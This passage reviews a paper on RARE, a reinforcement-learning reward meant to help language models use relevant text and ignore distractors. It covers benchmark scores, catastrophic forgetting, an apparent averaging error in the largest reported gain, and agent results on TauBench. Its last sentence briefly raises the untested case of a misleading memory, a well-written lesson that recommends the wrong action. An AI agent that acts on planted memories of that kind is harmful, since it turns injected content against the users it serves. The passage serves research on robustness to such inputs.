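Fine-tuning lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. Lee, Jo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages abilities a model already had. Adding RARE to the outcome reward gave higher scores than the outcome reward alone in all nine combinations, though here by only about 2 points. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward.

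The largest gain in the paper appears to be partly due to a calculation error. With random documents, the reported average for Qwen3-4B rises from 35.7 to 55.5 with RARE, but the 11 scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. The relative improvement is therefore about 25%, not the reported 55%.

Lee, Jo and colleagues tested three systems for rewriting prompts or managing context, and these gave little improvement. They suggest that these systems also rely on language models, which can be distracted by the same text and discard information that the task needs.

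RARE gives the model an extra reward for finding useful text, so it addresses the trade-off between resisting bad context and using good context more directly than a warning does. Masking attention heads can hide useful text along with the distractors. Both methods require access to the model's weights, and RARE also needs training examples with known useful passages, a second model to judge the results, and computing power for reinforcement learning.

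The benefit was less clear for agents. On the TauBench shop tasks with hard negatives, RARE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 13.0 to 22.4, but the outcome reward alone raised it to 23.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 21.9 before training with both rewards and 21.3 after. These tests didn't use memories from earlier tasks, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would reject a well-written lesson that recommends the wrong action.
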